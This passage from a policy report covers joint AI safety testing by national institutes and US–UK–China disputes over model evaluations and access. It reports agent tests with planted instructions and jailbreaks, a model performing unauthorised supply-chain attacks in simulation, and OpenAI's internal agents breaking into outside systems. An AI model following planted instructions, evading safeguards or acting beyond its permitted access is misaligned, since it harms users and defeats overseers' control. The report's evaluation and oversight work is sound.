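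The Network has no legal powers. It cannot demand a model from a company, make a member test one or rule on disagreements between members, and it issues no binding standards. Before the first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged the members to seek consensus on safety practices, particularly safety frameworks, the rules that companies such as Anthropic set for themselves. The members' three published joint exercises address the more basic question of whether institutes in different countries can run the same test and interpret the results in the same way.

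### Three exercises

| Exercise | Who led | Models | What they tested | Who ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | The three leads |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language strand | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages; cyber skills | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia |
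| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) | Two anonymous models in each strand | Safety of agents in nine languages; cyber skills | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office |

The pilot used a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The United States ran the general-knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a November study of who did what in the exercises.

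In the February exercise, Singapore put about 700 prompts to two models in each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaking.

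A third model acted as judge and scored the answers, and human reviewers checked its scores. Adan and colleagues note that the judge disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Some of the difficulty came from the languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals because they would be impolite, so a scorer looking for a plain "no" could easily misread the answer. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

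Singapore repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for each language. Japan and Australia also ran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a model's answers depend on the software and hardware it runs on.

### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, file search or bank transfers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. In 93 of them, the user openly asks for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In 38, the request is harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opens contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In the other 25, the request is harmless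 but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password.

Human reviewers judged that the larger agent, Model A, passed 33% to 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. The smaller agent, Model B, passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of about 23%.

An agent that refuses a task passes if the task is openly harmful but fails if it is harmless. It also fails a harmless task if it lacks the skill to use the tools, which reveals little about its safety. The overall pass rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. In Kiswahili, Model A passed 31 of the 93 openly harmful tasks, 30 of the 38 with planted instructions and 18 of the remaining 25, or 51% overall. If the three groups had counted equally, the rate would have been 61%. France's institute concluded that an overall rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that each group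 needed its own.

An agent can also appear safer because it is less capable. Model B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on protecting sensitive information. Canada's reviewers, who handled Farsi, suspected that the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

South Korea compared 239 human verdicts on English tasks with the verdicts on their Korean translations. Fifty tasks passed in English and failed in Korean, and nine did the reverse. Kenya wrote a task that asked the agent to pose as a phone company's customer service and get a customer to change a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Canada translated the task into Telugu, and Singapore ran it. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu.

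### When a model does the scoring

Reading 156 transcripts in each language for each agent is slow, so Singapore also had two models score them. The table shows how often the model judges disagreed with the human reviewers, using figures from the national teams' chapters.

| Language | Who reviewed it | Larger judge: fraud, data leaks | Smaller judge: fraud, data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | France | 10%, 20% | 14%, 34% |
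| English | Australia, among others | 12%, 20% | 16%, 34% |
| Hindi | Singapore | 27%, 25% | 44%, 52% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 30%, 45% | 38%, 45% |
| Telugu | Canada | 35–40% overall | 35–40% overall |
| Mandarin | Australia | 34%, 52% | 45%, 65% |

Seah and colleagues report that the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, although Mandarin looks worse in this table. The overall results exclude cases that the human reviewers marked as impossible to assess, for instance because a tool had crashed. Australia attributes part of its gap to such cases, so it probably counted them. Which language comes out worst therefore depends on whether the institutes count these cases.

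The judges made two common mistakes. They sometimes misread the request, for example by treating a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They also excused agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human reviewers counted these cases as failures because the agent had already partly complied. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but they were stricter in Mandarin.

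An overall score can hide these mistakes completely. Japan's institute published human and automated pass rates for Model A in English, and its percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passes, human reviewers | Passes, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Planted instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless but risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
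| All tasks | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The humans and the judge both give a pass rate of 56%, but they disagree on at least 30 tasks. An institute that compared only the totals would conclude that the judge was excellent. Yet the two sets of results would lead to very different advice for a regulator, because the judge makes the agent look better at refusing to help criminals and much worse at resisting planted instructions than the humans do.

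Human reviewers did not always agree either. Australia, Japan and South Korea each checked Singapore's scoring of the English tasks. For Model B on the 25 harmless requests, Japan reported a pass rate of 28% (7 tasks) and Australia 12% (3 tasks). Most of their other English figures are the same or close, so they were almost certainly reading the same transcripts. Australia attributed the low rate mainly to tools that failed or output that stopped midway. The reviewers also disagreed about whether some requests were malicious, such as one to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test.

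### Settings, faults and a swapped label

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two other models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. They first used identical settings and then changed one thing at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. In one baseline run, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the easier set, Intercode, and about 10% on the harder one, Cybench. Model F succeeded in about 57% and 8%.

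When the testers raised temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's barely moved. Seah and colleagues suspect that two other settings caused the difference by limiting Model F, but not Model E, to its likelier next words. If so, an instruction to "test at temperature 1.0" would not have made the two models' outputs equally random. The report's key findings swap the two labels and name Model F as the model whose score fell.

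Faults in the puzzles lowered some scores. One prompt gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a result. In another puzzle, the agents could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. More capable models might have worked around these faults, so the same fault can lower one model's score but not another's.

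The testers also doubled the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million, with almost no gain. Model E reached the smaller limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might behave differently, and AISI's later results for GPT-5.5 with and without the cap confirmed this. A token limit agreed for 2025 models would therefore have understated the capabilities of 2026 models.

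### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They also distinguish setting the rules of a test from contributing tasks within rules that someone else has set. Robert Trager, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the proposal for jurisdictional certification.

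They coded 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise. The first two exercises have ten records each, and the third, which the United States did not join, has nine.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led all or part | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
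| Canada, Kenya (each) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise, or part of one, also ran models in it. Kenya's design role grew between the second exercise and the third, when it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Canada's position was similar. It translated, reviewed and analysed in both exercises but has no documented model runs in either. Since Canada is a rich country, lack of money cannot fully explain why some participants have no documented runs. By contrast, the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in the third exercise that others had designed.

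Seven of the 29 records contain no role, because the pilot's report named only its three leads. Adan and colleagues treat "not documented" as unreported rather than absent, and they acknowledge that reports may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's. Documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative. The two countries may have agreed to specialise in languages as a sensible division of labour. The researchers plan interviews to find out.

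Letting one institute run everything makes results easier to compare. If Singapore runs all nine languages on one platform, a difference between Farsi and French cannot come from different software. But nobody else can repeat the run, which matters if a government challenges the result. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least one strand, and keep using the data and tools it helped build. They also want automated judges checked separately in each language. These changes would make the results much easier to verify, though a little less uniform.

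Adan and colleagues note that the automated scoring worked worst in the languages of participants with the least control over it, but accept that their records cannot show that one caused the other. Hindi fits such a link poorly, because it was reviewed by Singapore, which led the strand. A simpler explanation is that the judges were weaker in these languages. The developer of the smaller judge claims support only for English. Kenya's institute would still have had a better chance of noticing the problem early if it had been able to run and test the judge itself.

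### What the members have agreed

After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
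- check for errors, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- include estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures

Several of these points address problems from the joint exercises. Reading transcripts would catch the misnamed file, and separate reporting would prevent a single pass rate from hiding opposite errors. But the members agreed only on principles, without setting numbers or scoring rules such as how many attempts to make, how many tokens to allow, how to treat a crashed run or what to do when a model cheats. METR could have published any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and satisfied all eight points, provided it explained its choice.

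The members left five questions open. They did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the capability could cause harm, what to prioritise when time and money are short, or how flexible a report template should be. They were unsure how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models, and how much to publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The question of how much to publish is the hardest for joint work, because an institute that receives only another's conclusion cannot check how the other reached it. Britain committed to leading work on more detailed best-practice documents later in 2026.

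### Relying on another institute's finding

None of the three exercises was meant to lead one institute to accept another's verdict on a model in place of its own test, and none did. Seah and colleagues say that the test results were not the main purpose of the third exercise. The pilot's report named its one model, but the reports on the later exercises do not show which model got which score, so no government could have acted on those scores. Anyone could also download most of the models, so the institutes never had to deal with an unreleased model that a company would show to one country and not to another.

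The exercises did establish a narrower form of reliance, in which Singapore accepted Kenya's reading of the Kiswahili transcripts and Canada's reading of the Telugu ones as the human verdict. This is sensible because the local institute knows something the lead does not. Replacing those reviewers with a judge model would be risky, since in Telugu the model would have disagreed with them on roughly 55 to 62 of 156 tasks.

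The best evidence that a technical finding is reliable is a second institute repeating the test. Shared code makes this easier, but it also means that institutes share its mistakes. If Britain, Australia and the AI Office all use a test task that gives the wrong file name, their scores will agree but will all be too low. A government that wanted to rely on a foreign finding would do better to ask for the transcripts, the exact model version and the settings, then rerun a sample with its own tools. Institutes that only review other people's output cannot do the rerun.

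The United States led part of the pilot and ran models in it. In the second exercise, its only recorded contribution was input on the cybersecurity analysis, and it took no part in the third. Neither Seah and colleagues nor Adan and colleagues give a reason. The members still listed the United States as part of the Network after the San Diego meeting, so it had not left.

The absence of CAISI, the American institute, made little difference to the third exercise's technical work, since the testers used an implementation of Cybench that CAISI had written and published. It mattered more for scoring. The nine participants learned how their reviewers differed over partial compliance, crashed runs and ambiguous requests, but CAISI's reviewers did not take part in that comparison. If CAISI and another institute now reported different pass rates for the same agent, there would be no record of how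 the American scorers read a transcript. The United States is home to many of the companies that build frontier models, and its government can affect who tests them, as the 2026 dispute over British access showed. The other members are therefore most likely to need foreign findings from the United States, but they have practised most with one another.

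## National findings that cross borders: three disputes

During 2025 and 2026, the US government made several decisions about AI models that affected people in other countries. It published findings on how capable and safe Chinese models were. It reportedly asked American companies to hold new models back from British testers, and it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users' access to two models. No common standard covered these decisions, and no body that both sides trusted could check the facts behind them.

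### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and to look for security risks in using them.

CAISI also tests American models before release, under voluntary agreements. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none.

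CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" when he announced the results, and he called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His framing gave readers in Beijing a reason to ask who had chosen the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong. CAISI had done four more evaluations by the end of July 2026, the last jointly with AISI.

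| Published | Chinese model | American models compared | Result on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Level with GPT-5, about 8 months older |
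| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
| July 2026 (with AISI) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Well behind on cyberattacks, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

All these Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and test them without permission. The argument is therefore almost entirely about how to measure them.

The evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 is the clearest example. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

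CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI picked the values that best fitted the results and rescaled them so that a 400-point increase in capability means ten times the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts success about 76% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

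A single score hides where the difference comes from. These are the results that went into it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
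| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |

The benchmark results seem to support DeepSeek's claim of parity on the first six benchmarks, where V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, and CAISI's verdict on the last three, where V4 averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%.

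The weighting also affects the size of the lead. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, so the single reasoning test counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. In a simple average of the scores, Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points if each field counts equally and by 4.8 if each benchmark does. Either choice is defensible. CAISI did commit to its tests before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check its set-up.

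One factual disagreement remains, over why V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software test but by 34 on the private one, PortBench. DeepSeek could hardly have trained V4 on PortBench or on the ARC tasks, which only a few outsiders may have seen. It may have trained on material close to the public tests, or V4 may be worse at long jobs than at short repairs. Nobody can tell which from the scores, and only DeepSeek can inspect the training data that would settle it.

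### Months, percentages and rankings

Other estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ from CAISI's eight months, and much of the difference comes from what each one measures. The research group Epoch AI put open models about four months behind in May 2026. In July, UK AISI found that on cyber tasks the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI and AISI agree on cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, released in June, level with Opus 4.6, released in February.

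Chinese media tend to express the AI gap between China and the US as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast the leading models are improving. If the best American model scores 100 points, the best Chinese model scores 94 and the leaders gain one point a month, the lag is six months. If the leaders gain two points a month, the lag is three months. Percentage gaps also shrink on easy tests, because no model can score above 100%. V4 was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and 42% behind on ARC-AGI-2.

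A model's ranking can also fall without the model getting worse. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached the top of the Arena coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall that month. By September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released stronger models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

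CAISI also plotted a trend in which the American lead was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The objection is reasonable, though an outside index also depends on its makers' choices. By late November, Artificial Analysis had changed its methodology, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best American model then scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, a gap of 28%. Seven weeks earlier, China Daily had put the gap at 3%.

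Some of the change was probably real. Tom's Hardware links it to tighter American rules on renting chips across Asia and to new defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, and a possible lag of up to nine months. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which several leading Chinese labs deny. If the accusation is true, it would help explain why the gap had been so small, but a benchmark cannot show where a model learned its skills.

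### Two institutes, one Chinese model

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot had released the model's weights. Their finding covered only cyber skills, and they called it preliminary because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two of these tests.

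The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was the simulated 32-step network attack that AISI had used on Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and an American model had finished it in six of ten. The exact 95% interval for one success in ten is about 0.3% to 45%, which overlaps with the interval for six in ten, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap than the number of completed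 attacks.

Small differences in set-up affected even this shared work. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 gives the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, while the joint assessment gives it 24%, a gap of nearly three times that error. The gap changes no conclusion here, because the American models score far higher, but it would matter a great deal if a rule set the danger threshold at 23%.

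The testers also turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so they tested versions the public cannot use. To find out what a criminal can download today, it would be equally fair to compare Kimi K3 with the American models as sold, including their refusals. Kimi K3 would then look much closer to the frontier, or ahead of it.

### Are they safe?

In September 2025, the gap in safety between DeepSeek's models and American ones looked much larger than the gap in skill. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given.

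By July 2026 the findings were mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious cyber questions. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to hijack but GLM-5.2 was not, so the claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack does not hold in general.

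For its safety tests, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American models through their developers' services, with the usual filters on. CAISI acknowledges that testing through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might have given different results, especially on safety. CAISI's approach suits a company that plans to run the weights itself, but it probably overstates the danger to someone who uses the developer's service. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the model's refusals entirely, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

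Political bias is even harder to measure in a way both countries would accept. CAISI scored models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, and in December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The difference between languages is informative even if one disputes the list. But an American agency wrote the list, and Beijing would dispute that many of the talking points are inaccurate.

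An agreed standard would settle much of this dispute without new inspectors, since testers in any country can download the models. Governments would have to agree on the benchmarks and their weights, the version of the American models, and the definition of the lag. Most of the estimates would then converge, and a laboratory in Shanghai could rerun CAISI's work. But testers still could not use the standard to determine whether DeepSeek had trained on test material. Private tests also have to be kept secret. An American agency currently holds PortBench, so Chinese developers have to trust its results. Giving such tests to an organization that neither government controls would help, but it would require trust that both sides now lack.

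### Who may test an American model?

AISI has no legal right to access American models and has relied on companies' goodwill since Britain set it up in 2023. For a while this worked well. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. The article puts the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million (about $480 million) and CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million.

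Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that comparable American organisations had received the model before launch but AISI had not. The Next Web could not verify this independently (*Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Its article adds that Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5 instead of 5.1.

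A possible explanation emerged three weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (recounted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Some parts of this account are much better supported than others.

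| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| Washington asked for a US review first | A senior US official told Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg; neither was named |
| Anthropic held the model back because of the request | Politico's reading; Anthropic has not said so |
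| Comparable American organisations got the model | The Financial Times alone |
| Washington withdrew the request by 11 October | The Telegraph alone |

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to partners at home and abroad. That is consistent with the request but does not prove that the request was the reason.

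The US official described the review as "our policy with every new frontier model". But ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes the Cabinet Office, the British government department, as saying that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The two statements could both be true if American testers had finished with Astra first, which is plausible given CAISI's agreement with OpenAI. Otherwise, the policy was newer or looser than the official claimed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month on which Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so Mythos 5.1 may not have been the only model it withheld.

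Reports of the reversal all trace back to The Telegraph. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, credits the newspaper, and Reuters got no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also credits The Telegraph, and adds that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The Telegraph's report may well be right, since a government that had just won a concession would have reason to tell a newspaper. But it doesn't make clear whether Washington dropped the policy, made an exception for Britain or merely stopped objecting to particular models.

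### What AISI could still find out

AISI kept testing the models it could access. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on. AISI could also test any Chinese open-weight model without needing permission.

AISI could establish very little about Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had limited the model to a set of American organisations. AISI could not even test the released version through a public interface, as outsiders usually can. It could not determine whether the new model finished the simulated network attack more often than its predecessor, or whether its safeguards held. British banks and hospitals would have had to rely on Anthropic's description of the model's capabilities to prepare for them.

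A missing model can also distort findings about other models. AISI measures how far Chinese models lag by finding which closed model an open one matches and how old the closed model is. If the newest American models are missing from its data, the frontier looks lower than it is and the trend flatter. Continued exclusion could have made Chinese models look closer to the lead than they were, and most readers of the estimate would not have known about the gap in access.

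Britain could have relied on CAISI's results for Mythos 5.1, if CAISI had any and chose to share them. CAISI publishes some scores for American models, but often as comparisons in reports on Chinese models. For example, outsiders can learn from one such report that Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench. A foreign government that wanted the transcripts, or answers about the set-up, would have to ask CAISI. British politicians could not easily question their own testers either. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that his House of Commons committee had asked to meet AISI in July and got no confirmation until that week, for a date when Parliament was not sitting.

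A common evaluation standard would have changed almost nothing in this dispute. AISI and CAISI already had enough in common to publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and they had agreed two years earlier to share access to models. Washington objected to the order in which governments saw the model, which rules about token limits or scoring do not address. At most, a standard could have shown the gap in access by requiring any government that relied on a model to list the institutes that had tested it and the access each one had. Britain needed either a right of access to the model, like the one that the 22 leaders who signed the September call wanted for independent evaluators, or a promise from Washington to finish its review by a fixed date.

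The American argument supports only a short delay, perhaps of weeks. A model that is unusually good at attacks could reveal weaknesses in American systems, and a government may reasonably want to repair those before others find them. The argument weakens with every day that outside companies are already using the model.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In the third dispute, the US government acted on its own finding, with effects far beyond the United States. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later Lutnick sent the company an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", inside or outside the country. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

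According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the directive also shut out foreign staff at other American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. On 26 June the government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for a restricted group, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. Biometric Update reports that the shutdown lasted 18 days.

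The government acted after someone reported a way around the models' safeguards. RUSI attributes the directive to concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to a disagreement about how serious the reported flaw was. Biometric Update says the episode left open questions including what evidence supported the restriction and how anyone might review it. Lutnick had sent his reasons in a letter to one company.

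The directive's wording leaves at least three separate questions open. The first is whether the bypass worked, which a tester with the model and the method could have determined in an afternoon. The second is whether it gave an attacker anything that other models did not. The third is why nationality should matter, since an American criminal could use the same bypass.

iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter in which a group of security experts addressed the second question. They accepted that the models could find software flaws and write working exploits, but argued that other models could too, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. They also argued that the ban mainly took the best tools away from defenders.

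CAISI's figures, published in July after the ban had ended, partly support them. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%. On ExploitBench, though, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 about 41%, and even Kimi K3, which came out after the letter, never reached the most serious stage. Anthropic's models were not far ahead at everything, but they probably were at writing complete exploits, the skill that mattered most to the government. These scores are for the April preview, not the two models that Lutnick restricted, which is another reason someone should have tested those two.

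CAISI was the obvious body to check the reason for removing the product. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the directive, so its agreement would have persuaded few people abroad. AISI would have been the natural second opinion and the most credible foreign one. As the directive was worded, however, British testers were foreign nationals and lost access along with everyone else, unless the government made an exception for them.

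### What could a foreign user do?

A hospital in Lisbon that had built its security checks on Fable 5 had no standing in an exchange of letters between Lutnick and Anthropic. It could complain to Anthropic, which was obeying an order, or to its own government, which knew no more than the hospital did. American courts offered little recourse either. The phrase about emerging and foundational technologies matches the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review. If the directive rested on that Act, even Anthropic could hardly have challenged it in court for relying on thin evidence.

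When an EU country bans a product, other member states hear the reasons and can object. Foreign users of Fable 5 had no similar procedure. But even the EU's fastest timetable takes up to 60 days, and the Fable 5 ban lasted 18. An effective review for AI models would have to begin within days, with an independent tester checking the basic claim while the restriction stayed in place.

An agreed standard would have helped more here than in the British case, though only with part of the problem. It could have specified in advance what safeguards must withstand, such as a set number of hours of expert effort, and what should happen if they fail. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces general-purpose jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a rule that suspended a model after any successful bypass would force governments to suspend nearly all of them. A workable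 rule would compare what the bypass unlocks with what people can already get elsewhere, as the security experts asked. Somebody would still have had to run the test, and the standard could not have required Washington to admit a foreign tester or publish the result.

The episode worried the national institutes. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's institute, told Yoo (2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*) that delegates at a July meeting in Seoul had asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again. Kim also feared that tighter American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a disadvantage. The delegates' request is modest, and Washington could grant it without a treaty. Advance notice of a shutdown would let a Korean hospital find another supplier, but Korea's institute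 could judge whether the shutdown was justified only if it also received the evidence and a working copy of the model to test.

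## Who established the facts of two 2026 incidents

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into two outside systems, a statistics portal of Medicare (Australia's public health insurance scheme) and Hugging Face. Both times, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. Investigators of such break-ins need records from the victim and the developer, whereas foreign governments in the disputes over American models mostly lacked a model to test.

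### Two companies, two sets of logs

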